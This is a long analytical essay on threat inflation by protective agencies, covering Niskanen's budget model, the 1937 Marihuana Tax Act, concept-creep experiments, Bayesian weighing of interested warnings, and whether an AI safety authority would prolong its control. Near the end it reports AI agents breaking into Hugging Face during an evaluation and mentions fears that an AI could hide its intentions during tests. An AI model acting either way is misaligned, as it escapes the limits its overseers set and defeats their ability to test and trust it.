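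In Niskanen's model, the bureau conceals its costs, but the legislature knows how much it values the service. A protective agency may be able to influence that value too. If frightening reports raised a from 100 to 120 in the example, the bureau could promise 50 inspections and collect $3.5 million. Niskanen's model doesn't include this effect, but the example shows how much a budget-seeking agency could gain by exaggerating a danger.

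Miller and Moe object that the legislature in Niskanen's model gives away its entire gain and lets the bureau make the final decision, although in real budgeting the legislature decides. Niskanen had argued that members who want a lot of a bureau's services dominate the committee that oversees it, and that the committee gives the full legislature a take-it-or-leave-it choice. Miller and Moe answer that research on budgeting had often found appropriations committees to be frugal. In their version of the model, the committee bargains for its own advantage, and a budget-seeking bureau does not necessarily oversupply. The outcome depends mainly on how the legislature organizes itself and its oversight. *A Critical Comment on Niskanen's Model* (Casas-Pardo and Puchades-Navarro, 2001) treats the bureau as the only seller and the politicians as the only buyer, and concludes that this relationship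 alone never produces oversupply.

Niskanen also revised his view of what officials want. By 1975, according to *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (Weimer, 2013), an obituary by a former student, he was focusing on the "discretionary budget", the gap between what a bureau receives and the least it needs to do its work. Civil servants can't take this money home, so they benefit from it in other ways, such as not having to manage very hard. An official who wants a larger discretionary budget would welcome more money but might well refuse an unfunded new duty.

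In 1991 Niskanen accepted that some officials are zealots who believe in their bureau's work. Weimer describes the evidence for the original model as mixed. Senior American civil servants, for instance, have favored less spending than the general public does, even on matters their own departments handle. Niskanen himself left his job as Ford's chief economist because he would not prepare analyses supporting import quotas on cars, which is not what his theory would predict of an official.

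### Telling the explanations apart

People other than agency officials also exaggerate dangers, and for different reasons. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials knew that Saddam Hussein had once sought nuclear weapons. This may have led them to read his lack of cooperation with inspectors as proof that he was hiding some, which would be a psychological error. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, emphasizes the aims of elected leaders and argues that the Bush administration withheld or manipulated information that would have weakened its case for war. In his account, the people inflating the threat wanted an invasion rather than a larger agency budget. A fear may also come from a society's common ideas about foreigners or enemies. These explanations imply different things about the historical record.

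| Source of the exaggeration | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| An agency's interests | Its estimates rise and fall with its needs, and are calmer in private than in public |
| Psychological bias | Officials believe the same things in private, even when the belief harms their agency |
| Elected leaders' aims | Politicians start the alarm and time it to suit their plans, sometimes against the agency's advice |
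| Shared ideas | The fear is common before the agency takes it up, including among people with nothing to gain |

Most real cases will fit more than one row. Officials who fear blame for missing a danger may behave much like officials defending a budget.

### The Federal Bureau of Narcotics and marijuana

The US Federal Bureau of Narcotics is a useful test because historians have had access to its files. The Treasury Department founded it in 1930 to enforce the Harrison Act of 1914, which controlled opiates and cocaine, and Harry Anslinger ran it for more than 30 years. In 1937 Congress passed the Marihuana Tax Act, which brought marijuana under federal control. Heroin and cocaine had not gone away, so marijuana added to the bureau's work rather than replacing an old threat. The case is more informative about premise 3 than about premise 2.

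The claims put to Congress were alarming. The Senate Finance Committee's report on the bill blamed the drug for "many violent crimes" and warned that peddlers were giving it to high-school children. It also said that continued use "results many times in impotency and insanity". "Many times" does not specify how often, so the claim describes a worst case without its probability. No witness at the congressional hearings presented primary evidence about the drug's effects, and the members do not seem to have asked for any.

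Howard Becker gave the best-known explanation of the Act in *Outsiders* (1963). He called people like Anslinger "moral entrepreneurs", whose energy overcomes public indifference and produces a new rule. Becker conceded that the officials' motives were hard to know, but thought it enough to assume that they saw wrongdoing that belonged in their jurisdiction and moved to put it there. In a commentary titled *Howard S. Becker, Outsiders*, the historian William McAllister points out how little evidence Becker had. Becker searched for articles about marijuana in an index of American periodicals that listed more than 50,000 articles a year. He found four from the two years before July 1937, when the Treasury was drafting the bill and Congress was considering it, and 17 from the following two years. The bureau had supplied material for many of the marijuana stories, but four articles in two years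 would be very little publicity for a crusade.

Dickson (1968), in *Bureaucracy and morality*, concluded from the timing of the bureau's publicity that Anslinger had acted as a bureaucrat rather than a moralist. Most of the publicity came after the Act, whereas a moralist would have convinced the public that marijuana was evil before securing the law. A bureaucrat would have built up support for the new powers afterward. With its budget steadily falling, the bureau "tried to appear more necessary" and to widen its scope.

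The bureau's budget did fall. *Narcotics Enforcement in the 1930s*, an online exhibit from the museum of the Drug Enforcement Administration, which now does the bureau's work, gives the early figure as $1,712,998, enough for 271 agents and 426 office employees. By 1936 the budget was about $1.25 million, just over a quarter less, although consumer prices had fallen too. If Anslinger wanted the Act for the money, it did little to reverse the decline, and the budget stayed at around $1.3 million for the rest of the decade.

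Dickson's argument based on the publicity is also weaker than it looks. A moralist who believed that marijuana drove people insane would want the law as soon as possible, and a bureaucrat who needed votes in Congress would have reason to frighten people before the vote.

A more serious objection comes from the files. *The Marijuana Conviction* (Bonnie and Whitebread, 1974) shows that for years the bureau turned down the kind of power Dickson says it was seeking. It preferred to have the states ban marijuana under a model law, the Uniform Narcotic Drug Act. When Representative Hamilton Fish introduced a bill in 1933 to add marijuana to the Harrison Act, Anslinger replied that Congress should wait until all the states had acted.

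His reason was partly legal. Congress had written the Harrison Act as a tax because it doubted that it could ban drugs directly. The courts accepted this for opiates and cocaine, which came almost entirely from abroad. Marijuana grew beside American roads, so controlling it would have meant policing local farming. Legitimate medical production was shrinking, and a tax on marijuana would have raised much less than it cost to collect, so a court might have decided that it was not really a tax. If the Harrison Act had covered marijuana, the bureau could then have lost its authority over heroin and cocaine.

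In 1935 two members of Congress from New Mexico proposed to ban interstate shipments of marijuana. The bureau recommended that the Treasury oppose both bills because it saw no evidence of "an appreciable degree of interstate traffic", even though it was campaigning fervently against the drug in the states. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a drug that people grow and smoke in the same town could still be dangerous. But the bureau chose the facts that suited it for each audience, describing the drug's horrors to state legislators and the lack of interstate traffic to the Treasury.

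Assistant Secretary Stephen Gibbons overruled the bureau in April 1935, and the Treasury told Congress it had no objection to the bills. Bonnie and Whitebread can only surmise that the bureau and its outside allies had frightened people in the states so successfully that political pressure for a federal law was building. In October 1936 Gibbons wrote that if even a small fraction of what he had read was true, the drug was "frighteningly devastating". On this view, the bureau had raised an alarm to get others to do a job, and its superiors then believed the alarm and gave the job to the bureau.

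Anslinger cooperated after that. He first proposed a treaty with Mexico and Canada, because a Supreme Court decision about migratory birds had allowed Congress to exceed its usual powers to carry out a treaty. Mexico was unwilling. The Treasury's general counsel, Herman Oliphant, then copied a 1934 law that restricted machine guns through a prohibitive tax. The Supreme Court upheld that law in March 1937, and the Treasury sent its marijuana bill to Congress two weeks later. The bill taxed transfers at $1 an ounce for registered buyers and $100 an ounce for everyone else. By then Anslinger had directed his allies to turn their campaign toward Washington.

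Bonnie and Whitebread's account fits this record better than Becker's or Dickson's. The bureau's budget was already falling when it turned down federal powers in 1933 and 1935, so a shrinking budget alone cannot explain much. The museum describes Anslinger as ambivalent because he thought marijuana was a serious threat but worried about enforcing another law with too little staff and money. The museum has a reason to make the bureau's founder look restrained, but the Treasury's correspondence supports that description. His reluctance also fits Niskanen's revised theory better than the original, since a new duty without new money would have made his job harder.

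The bureau may still have inflated the threat. McAllister says that Anslinger adjusted his figures on drug abuse throughout his career to suit his purposes. He reported much higher use than in the previous few years when he wanted a larger appropriation or more legal authority, but reported lower use and credited the bureau for it when he feared cuts or criticism. McAllister doesn't list the figures behind this claim, but if he is right, the estimates moved with the agency's needs, which is strong evidence for premise 3.

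It also complicates Friedman's remark about hype. An agency in danger of losing money can warn that the threat is growing or claim that its work is reducing the threat. According to McAllister, Anslinger did the latter when he feared cuts. Someone looking only for exaggerated threats would miss this kind of manipulation.

The bureau did not create the fear of marijuana from nothing, either. Adam Rathge's dissertation traces medical debate, social concern and legal restrictions back to the nineteenth century. Musto's *The History of the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937* (1972) attributes the Act largely to pressure from local enforcement agencies and other groups who associated the drug with Mexicans. Musto also found that the bureau had resisted the burden of enforcing a federal law. This supports the explanation from shared ideas. In his commentary *David Musto, "The Marihuana Tax Act of 1937"*,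 McAllister agrees that there was pressure from below but doubts that racism or the Depression was the main factor behind the Act's timing or contents. In *What's the Big Idea?*, he argues that officials had secret national security reasons and gave the public less important ones. This is possible, but the legal and political pressures in Bonnie and Whitebread's account already explain most of the delay and the sudden change.

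Anslinger was much less hesitant about racehorses. In the early and mid-1930s, newspapers reported that trainers were drugging horses with heroin, cocaine and other stimulants, and the public was outraged. Anslinger declared war on the trainers, and the resulting cases helped make him and the bureau widely known. Friedman's theory explains the contrast well. Agents who already pursued heroin and cocaine could do so at a racetrack without new laws or methods, whereas pursuing marijuana would have taken them into fields and gardens all over the country. An agency looking for extra work is likely to prefer a danger it already knows how to fight.

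### What keeps exaggeration in check

An agency can correct a rival's exaggeration when the exaggeration would cost it money. If the army overstates an enemy's strength to pay for more soldiers, the air force may fear for its budget and dispute the claim. Friedman expects the most competition between closely related units, such as different parts of the navy, because they draw on the same funds. Spending cuts intensify this competition.

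Rivals may also gain more by cooperating. Since the 1960s the American armed services have each received a fairly stable share of the defense budget. An argument that raises total spending therefore helps all of them, while a service gains little by disputing a threat that another service emphasizes. Independent analysts are a better check, and Friedman thinks the Central Intelligence Agency usually gives more accurate estimates than military intelligence because accuracy is its mission. Even so, the agency may soften its conclusions to avoid being the only one to disagree, or because the military has persuaded the president, whom the agency serves.

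Skeptical legislators can order an audit, call outside experts or refuse the money. They are more likely to do so when different parties control the presidency and Congress, since officials who disagree will leak information and hold hearings. A president may also play down an old threat to justify taking money from the agencies that fight it and spending that money on a new one. This limits how many threats a government can inflate at once, but it does not stop an agency from dropping the old threat and adopting the new one itself.

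Policies that burden particular people also encourage resistance. Friedman's example is the Vietnam War, when young men who might be drafted learned more about the war and were more likely to oppose it. In 1937 birdseed manufacturers, who used hemp seed, complained about the marijuana bill and officials quickly reached an agreement with them, but marijuana smokers had no trade association to represent them. The American Medical Association sent a witness against the bill, but the Democratic majority distrusted the AMA after it had fought the inclusion of health insurance in Social Security.

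The birdseed makers got their exemption without disputing anything Congress had heard about crime and insanity. Organized groups burdened by a policy, as AI companies would be under an AI safety authority, can limit how much an exaggerated threat hurts them without correcting the exaggeration for everyone else.

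## Sincere discovery, and what an agency's warning proves

If McAllister is right, Harry Anslinger adjusted his figures on drug abuse to suit his bureau's needs. But an official who never did this could still keep reporting threats after a danger had shrunk, and some of those threats could be real. So legislators deciding how much weight to give a warning need to ask more than whether the agency is lying.

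### Seeing more of what has become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested whether people's standards stay fixed as the thing they are looking for becomes rare. In the simplest experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6 percent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. For the other students, the share stayed at half and their standard did not change.

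In another experiment, students' idea of blue still expanded even though the researchers had told them in advance that blue dots would become less common. In a third, with 91 students, the researchers asked some to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again, and gave others the same instruction plus the chance of a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants. The instruction alone did not help. Adding the bonus made the effect about 30 percent smaller, on the researchers' statistical measure, than among students who had received neither. A small chance of winning $10 is a weak incentive, so a larger one might have worked better. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, students became stricter about what counted as blue.

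The same thing happened with more complicated judgments. Forty-eight students judged whether the people in 800 computer-generated faces were threats. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. Another 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

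Levari and colleagues suggest that well-meaning people in institutions may "fail to recognize the success of their own efforts" for this reason. In the invented valley, an inspector who used to find deep cracks in the levees might start to report hairline cracks as serious. The inspector would then understate how much the levees had improved, without meaning to mislead anyone.

Widening a concept is not always a mistake. No exact boundary separates purple from blue, and a society that has stopped most violent assaults may have good reasons to turn to lesser ones. The researchers take no position on whether such expansions are good. The harm comes when people compare this year's count with one from ten years ago without knowing that the standard has changed.

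### When people overlook rare things instead

Airport screeners and radiologists also look for rare things, but they tend to make the opposite error and miss them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one. In some experiments, making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent.

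Much of the difference seems to depend on whether people learn if they were right. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) tested this by having people judge colored dots both with and without feedback after each answer. As blue dots became rare, the 51 people in the main analysis called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they had no feedback, as in the original experiments, and fewer when they had it. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice themselves answering "no" more often and suspect that they have become too strict. People with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more cautious about answering "yes".

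A test of professionals on a task similar to their job gives little support to the idea that their standards expand as targets become rarer. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, to pick out abnormal blood cells that can be a sign of leukemia. When abnormal cells became rarer and there was no feedback, neither the professionals' standard nor that of 25 novices changed significantly. The researchers describe the expansion effect as "more inconsistent and weaker" than the tendency to overlook rare targets.

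Other attempts to repeat or extend the original finding have had mixed results:

- *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, describes two experiments that replicated the color effect. But a researcher commenting in March 2026 on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that seeks partners for replications, wrote that a student's online attempt had failed.
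- Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, reused the research-proposal design with statements about people's behavior. The 138 students applied the label of mental illness somewhat more widely as clear cases became rare, but the effect was small and the study barely large enough to detect it.
- In 2024 Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, could not replicate a finding that young women who see more thin bodies become readier to judge others overweight. It thought the design was probably at fault, because participants saw few bodies in the range where judgments were most likely to shift.
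- McDonagh and Sweeny (2025), in *Biased judgments of emotion are resistant to changes in the prevalence*, of anger, showed people faces that were angry in either 75 or 25 percent of trials. People leaned toward seeing anger in unclear faces, and they leaned just as far when anger was rare.

Psychologists also disagree about what causes the shift. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe one explanation, that people judge each item by its rank among those they have recently seen, so a dot between blue and purple looks bluer when most of the others are purple. They doubt that this fully explains the shift, because in earlier studies it appeared in judgments of women's bodies but not men's.

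The experiments support the claim that standards can expand when cases are ambiguous and nobody finds out who was right, but not that everyone who fights a problem will see it everywhere once it becomes rare. Protective agencies often work with such ambiguity and missing feedback. If the flood agency warns that the dam is weak and reinforces it, and the dam then holds, the agency can't tell whether the repair worked or the dam was sound all along. But it would learn about a missed danger very quickly, because the valley would flood. Lopsided feedback like this can change people's judgment. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which the researchers exaggerated how many cancers participants were missing. The participants became too ready to report cancer, even though it was rare.

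### Worried staff and unequal blame

An agency's staff may also be more worried than other people before they start work. In Clark and Wilson's terms, a purpose attracts those who care about it most. Suppose 100 equally well-informed engineers put the chance that the dam will fail within a decade at 5 percent on average, but ten of them put it at 20 percent or more. If only those ten think dam safety is worth a career, the agency's average estimate will be at least 20 percent, even though nobody has changed their estimate. Outsiders may be impressed that all ten agree the risk is high, but engineers who thought it was low would not have applied. Staff who later decide that the danger has passed have a reason to leave, and if they do, the views of those who remain will be more uniform.

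The ten may be more worried because they know more, in which case an agency that recruits them has better judgment than the profession as a whole. One way to find out is to ask specialists with the same knowledge who work elsewhere.

Officials also have to think about which mistake they would be blamed for. Suppose missing a real danger would damage an official's career nine times as much as raising a false alarm. If p is the chance that the danger is real, warning is safer for the official when 9p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 10 percent. If a miss harms the public only three times as much as a false alarm, the public would want a warning only when p is above 25 percent. Between 10 and 25 percent, a sincere official who fears blame will issue warnings that the public would be better off without.

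Some bias toward alarm is sensible. McDonagh and Sweeny use this reasoning to explain why people are quick to see anger: wrongly thinking a stranger is angry does little harm, while missing real anger could be dangerous. An agency that treats both mistakes as equally bad would serve the public poorly if one of them could leave a town flooded. The trouble comes from the difference between the harm a mistake does to the public and the harm it does to the official.

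That gap can be very large. In 2009 an earthquake killed about 300 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila. Three years later a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over reassurances that residents had received a few days before the earthquake. An appeals court cleared the scientists in 2014, but other experts will have noticed the legal risk of reassuring the public.

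Officials are sometimes blamed for false alarms, however. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Some of them developed a paralyzing nerve disorder, and David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control and had recommended the program, lost his job. Blame for a false alarm is most likely when the precaution visibly hurts particular people. If it costs each taxpayer only a few dollars, hardly anyone will complain, for the reasons Friedman gives.

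### A successor threat that was real

The Montreal Protocol shows that an institution can take up a new danger that suits it very well and be right to do so. Governments agreed to the treaty in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, because their chlorine was destroying ozone. Manufacturers replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and so do not deplete the ozone layer.

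But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The one that became standard in car air conditioning warms the planet more than 1,000 times as much over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Most HFCs are less potent than the CFCs they replaced, but demand for air conditioning was growing so quickly that emissions would have become a serious problem. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the treaty's members agreed to cut production and use of HFCs by roughly 80 percent over about three decades. The Kigali Amendment took effect in 2019, and 175 parties have joined it.

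Anyone judging by motive alone would have been suspicious. The treaty had a secretariat in Nairobi and a fund in Montreal that paid for poorer countries to change their equipment. By 2016 the world had almost stopped making CFCs, and work on the other ozone-depleting chemicals was scheduled to end. Regulating HFCs would give these bodies decades more work, on a danger that didn't directly involve ozone and that the treaty had helped to create. Some chemical companies had patented replacements for HFCs and would profit too.

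Under the definitions used here, the amendment was closer to mission creep than to goal succession, because the ozone work was not finished. But the treaty's members, who are its principals, added the new task openly, in one step and by consensus, which is unusual for mission creep.

An observer in 2016 could have found good reasons to believe the warning without trusting the secretariat. Any competent laboratory can measure how much heat a gas absorbs, and scientists in several countries were tracking the amount of HFCs in the air. The danger was also on record before the ozone bodies needed new work. In 1997, governments listed HFCs among the gases to be limited under the Kyoto Protocol, a separate climate treaty, when developing countries still had more than a decade to finish phasing out CFCs.

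The history of the proposal supports the same conclusion. Two island states, Mauritius and Micronesia, proposed an amendment on HFCs in 2009. Their interest was in stopping climate change, not in keeping an office open. India and some Gulf states, which worried about the cost of new coolants in hot countries, resisted for years and negotiated later deadlines in the final text. These governments had the motive and the experts to attack the science if it had been weak.

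The observer could also have looked at what the members were agreeing to. The amendment named a group of chemicals and set a schedule for reducing them, so outsiders could track progress. NATO's 1991 description of risks as "multi-faceted" and "multi-directional" included no comparable target or schedule.

The new task fitted the treaty's machinery perfectly, since the same officials already dealt with the same factories and repair workers. That fit would have been ambiguous evidence, because a self-serving organization prefers to expand into work it knows how to do, but governments that wanted the job done cheaply could sensibly have made the same choice. As with the March of Dimes, a good fit explains why an institution took up one danger rather than another, but it is weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

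Most of these checks worked because the properties of HFCs are easy to measure. The checks would have been much less useful for a danger that had never occurred, or one that only the agency's staff could examine. In such cases an observer has to decide how much to trust the agency's warning.

### How much a warning should change one's mind

Probability theory gives a way to work this out. Suppose 300 of 1,000 suspected dangers are real. Before hearing from anybody, an observer should give each one a 30 percent chance of being real. This starting estimate is called the *prior*.

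Suppose a disinterested assessor warns about 90 percent of real dangers and 10 percent of unreal ones, while an agency that benefits from alarm warns about 95 percent of real dangers and 60 percent of unreal ones. These figures are invented. When either does not warn, it gives an *all-clear*, a statement that the suspected danger is not serious.

| Out of 1,000 suspected dangers | Disinterested assessor | Interested agency |
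|---|---|---|
| Warnings about real dangers | 270 | 285 |
| Warnings about unreal dangers | 70 | 420 |
| Chance that a danger is real after a warning | 79% | 40% |
| All-clears about real dangers | 30 | 15 |
| All-clears about unreal dangers | 630 | 280 |
| Chance that a danger is real after an all-clear | 4.5% | 5.1% |

The assessor gives 340 warnings, and 270 of them are correct, so its warning raises the chance that a danger is real from 30 percent to about 79 percent. The agency gives 705 warnings, and only 285 are correct, so its warning raises the chance to about 40 percent. But the agency's all-clear is almost as informative as the assessor's, because an agency that warns so readily rarely gives an all-clear when the danger is real. Either all-clear lowers the chance to about 5 percent.

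A bias toward alarm therefore weakens an agency's warnings much more than its all-clears. But the agency gives principals fewer all-clears, 295 compared with 660 from the assessor.

The calculation uses only how often the agency warns, so the agency's sincerity doesn't affect the result. Its 60 percent rate of false alarms might come from deliberate exaggeration, or from expanding standards, worried recruits or fear of blame. Even an observer certain that the officials are honest should discount their warnings if honest officials in that position raise many false alarms.

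What a warning proves also depends on how common real dangers are. Suppose the agency succeeds so well that only 50 of the next 1,000 suspected dangers are real. If it keeps the same habits, it will issue about 618 warnings, only 12 percent fewer than before, although real dangers have fallen by 83 percent. About 8 percent of its warnings will be right, and even the disinterested assessor's will be right only about a third of the time. An agency can therefore sound almost as alarmed after its success as before it, even if nobody's standards expand.

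The result for all-clears depends on the agency having nothing to gain from giving one. The hypothetical flood agency built the dam, so it might want to hide a crack that would embarrass it. If it warned about only 60 percent of the real dangers of that kind, and still warned about 60 percent of the unreal ones, its all-clear would leave the chance of a real danger at 30 percent, where it started. Anslinger's lower figures for drug use are another exception, because he used them to claim credit. An agency goes against its own interest when it says it is no longer needed, but not when it says its work has brought the danger under control.

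Defenders of an agency may object that this approach commits the *genetic fallacy*, which means judging a claim by its source instead of by the evidence for it. They are right that a motive cannot make a warning false. In the example, 285 of the agency's 705 warnings are true, and its warning should make an observer more worried than before. Someone who dismissed the case against HFCs because the ozone secretariat benefited would have committed the fallacy. But people who cannot examine the evidence themselves are relying on the speaker's word, so it is reasonable to ask how often such speakers are wrong. Once they can check the evidence, the speaker's motive should matter much less.

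A 40 percent chance may also be enough to act on. If ignoring a real danger would cost $10 billion and a precaution that fully prevents it would cost $1 billion, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance that the danger is real is above 10 percent. If the precaution costs $5 billion, the chance has to be above 50 percent, so the assessor's warning would justify it but the agency's would not. At that cost, a legislature that followed this rule would ignore all the agency's warnings, including the 285 that were true.

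### Advice from an expert who wants something

In the example, the agency warns at fixed rates, whatever its audience does. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models an expert and a decision-maker who each anticipate the other's behavior. Only the expert knows the facts, and the expert can say anything without penalty. Both know that they want somewhat different things.

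Suppose a danger is equally likely to have any severity from 0 to 100. The legislature wants a response that matches the severity, and the agency wants one 10 points stronger. If the legislature believed every number the agency reported, the agency would add 10 to the true severity. The legislature would learn to subtract 10, the agency would add more, and soon the legislature could learn nothing from the exact numbers.

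Vague statements can still be credible. With a gap of 10 points, the most informative stable arrangement has two messages. The agency says "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above 30. The legislature responds with the average for each range, which is 15 or 65. When the danger is 30, the agency would like a response of 40, and since 15 and 65 are equally far from 40, it has no reason to prefer either message. Below 30 it does better with "low" and above 30 with "high", so neither side wants to change its behavior.

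"Low" narrows the danger to a range of 30 points, but "high" leaves a range of 70, so, as in the earlier calculation, the reassuring message from an expert who leans toward alarm is the more informative one. The expert can communicate less as the disagreement grows. With a gap of 1 point, the agency could report up to seven grades of danger. With a gap of 25 points or more, the legislature can learn nothing from what the agency says.

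The model counts against a simple reading of premise 4, in which agencies keep their powers by fooling their principals. A legislature that knows the agency's bias will not overestimate the danger on average, but it will be less well informed. This hurts the agency too, because it cannot convince the legislature when a danger is unusually severe. Exaggeration can work regularly only if principals underestimate the agency's bias or find it safer for themselves to go along with a warning they doubt.

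In practice, principals often do not know how biased an agency is, and experts can be mistaken about the facts. Experts can also hand over evidence, which the model rules out. The case against HFCs did not depend on trust in the ozone secretariat, because governments that disliked the conclusion could have the gases tested themselves.

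## Would an AI safety authority find new risks to keep its control?

An AI safety authority would often warn about systems that nobody had built yet, or that only its staff and a few companies could examine. Outsiders could therefore rarely check its claims the way they could check the case against HFCs. Premise 5 is that such an authority would share the traits of older protective organizations. People who accept this premise predict that the authority would find new risks whenever its powers were in doubt.

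That prediction combines three claims: the authority will announce new risks, it will claim more than the evidence supports, and those it answers to will extend its control as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence. An authority that described new risks accurately would be doing its job, and one that exaggerated them would do little harm if the legislature ignored it.

### New risks are almost certain

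The smallpox campaign could finish because it had a single virus to eradicate. An authority responsible for "AI risk" would have no such end point, even if it completely dealt with one danger. The term covers fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control. Each generation of models can also do things that the previous one could not.

An honest authority would therefore keep announcing new risks as long as developers kept making new systems. Some of the risks would be serious. In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation on them. In September, a committee of the UK Parliament asked the British government whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after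 the incident, or whether it was considering new legal requirements.

If an AI safety authority had existed that summer, its officials would have announced a new danger and been right. Anyone who treated every such announcement as a sign of self-interest would have held their warning about the break-in against them.

Announcements alone are very weak evidence of motive. Suppose an honest authority would announce some new risk in 95 percent of years and a self-serving one in 99 percent. An observer who thought both kinds equally likely should, after an announcement, raise their estimate of the chance that the authority is self-serving from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

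A more useful test is whether the new risk justifies the powers the authority wants to keep. The Hugging Face break-in is a strong argument for isolating agents properly during tests and for making companies report such incidents. It is a weaker argument for limiting the size of training runs, because OpenAI could have run the same evaluation with agents it already had. If officials responded to every new danger by asking for the same power, legislators would have reason to be suspicious even if all the dangers were real.

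### Whether the warnings would go beyond the evidence

An authority would have good reasons to keep some test results secret. If it published the questions it used to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, developers could train their models to pass, and criminals might learn from the questions. But with results kept secret, legislators would have to take the officials' word for what the tests had found. This would create the opportunity for exaggeration described in premise 3, and expanding standards or fear of blame could lead even honest officials to overstate what they had seen.

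But unlike the Federal Bureau of Narcotics in 1937, the authority would regulate people who knew more about the subject than it did. AI companies build the models, test them first and employ many of the leading researchers, so they could dispute a false alarm in detail. Governments now depend heavily on what the companies tell them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims still rest entirely on tests that the companies run themselves or give to outside testers they choose. Officials who exaggerated the dangers of an existing model could expect its maker to object, but the maker would also have a reason to understate them, so legislators might hear two biased accounts.

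A ban would gradually weaken this check. If nobody may build a system above a certain size, no company can test one and show that it is harmless. Researchers would move to other work or join the authority, and after ten years most of the people able to dispute its warnings might work for it. The authority might still be right about the danger, but enforcing the ban would prevent the experiments that could show whether it was.

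Outsiders can check some of what a government body reports. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, compared the hacking abilities of leading models that anyone can download with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Recent downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A shorter gap is more alarming because defenders have less time before criminals can use the same abilities freely. But other researchers can run their own tests on the same models, so the institute would have trouble exaggerating the change for long.

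Nobody can run a similar check on the chance that a future superintelligence would escape control. Exaggeration is therefore most likely to go uncorrected on the risk that would justify the strongest powers.

### Why principals might keep extending its control

When donors to the March of Dimes lost interest, they stopped giving. Companies under an AI safety authority could not stop obeying it, nor could taxpayers stop funding it. Only a legislature or the members of a treaty could end its control. Keeping the restrictions would look much safer to them, because another year would do limited harm, while ending them might allow someone to build a system that killed everybody.

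This way of putting the choice is misleading, because another year of restrictions helps only as much as it reduces the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, and argues that advanced AI might cure the diseases that kill most of them. If a year of safety research lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about 8 million lives on average. The delay would lose as many lives if AI could have prevented about one in eight of that year's deaths. This comparison counts only people alive today, as Bostrom's paper does, and anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer wait. Either way, legislators need to know how quickly the risk is falling, because officials who report only how much risk remains will make an extension look better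 than it is.

Bostrom's simplest model shows how much the length of a wait depends on the estimate of danger. It looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (2.5 percent) and m₁ the chance after a successful launch (about 0.07 percent). Let p be the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. The best time to wait is then

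t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Suppose research reduces the danger by 10 percent a year, which makes r about 0.105. The best wait is then about eight months if p is 20 percent, and more than nine years if p is 50 percent. An authority that convinced its principals that p was 50 percent when it was really 20 could gain almost nine extra years without naming a new risk. The exact waiting times depend on Bostrom's assumptions, such as a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch, and the mathematician Häggström calls Bostrom's case for speed "abhorrent". But many other ways of weighing delay against danger would also be sensitive to p.

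### Pauses that never end

Since at least 2023, critics of a pause in AI development have warned that it could become indefinite even if everyone meant it to be short. They argue that if developers have to prove a new system is safe, they may never succeed, because the main fear is that an AI would hide its intentions during the tests. The original danger would then never officially end, so the authority would not need a new threat to keep its control.

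Ending a pause could also become more dangerous the longer it lasted. Chips and algorithms might go on improving while nobody was allowed to use them for large training runs. Suppose the cost of a given amount of training fell tenfold every three years. After a nine-year pause, the same money would pay for 1,000 times as much training, and companies might make in months the progress that would otherwise have taken years. Officials who warned legislators about this jump would be telling the truth, and their warning would grow stronger every year. People who opposed AI for other reasons, such as workers afraid for their jobs, might also campaign to keep the pause.

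Some temporary pauses have ended, while others have led to lasting bans. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year they agreed on stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and most of the work resumed. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the German government suspended a plan to extend the lives of the country's reactors, and closed the oldest ones, for what it said would be three months. That summer parliament voted to shut every reactor by 2022, and the last three closed in 2023. The nuclear powers paused weapons testing in 1958. The Soviet Union broke the pause in 1961, but two years later the main powers signed a lasting ban on tests above ground.

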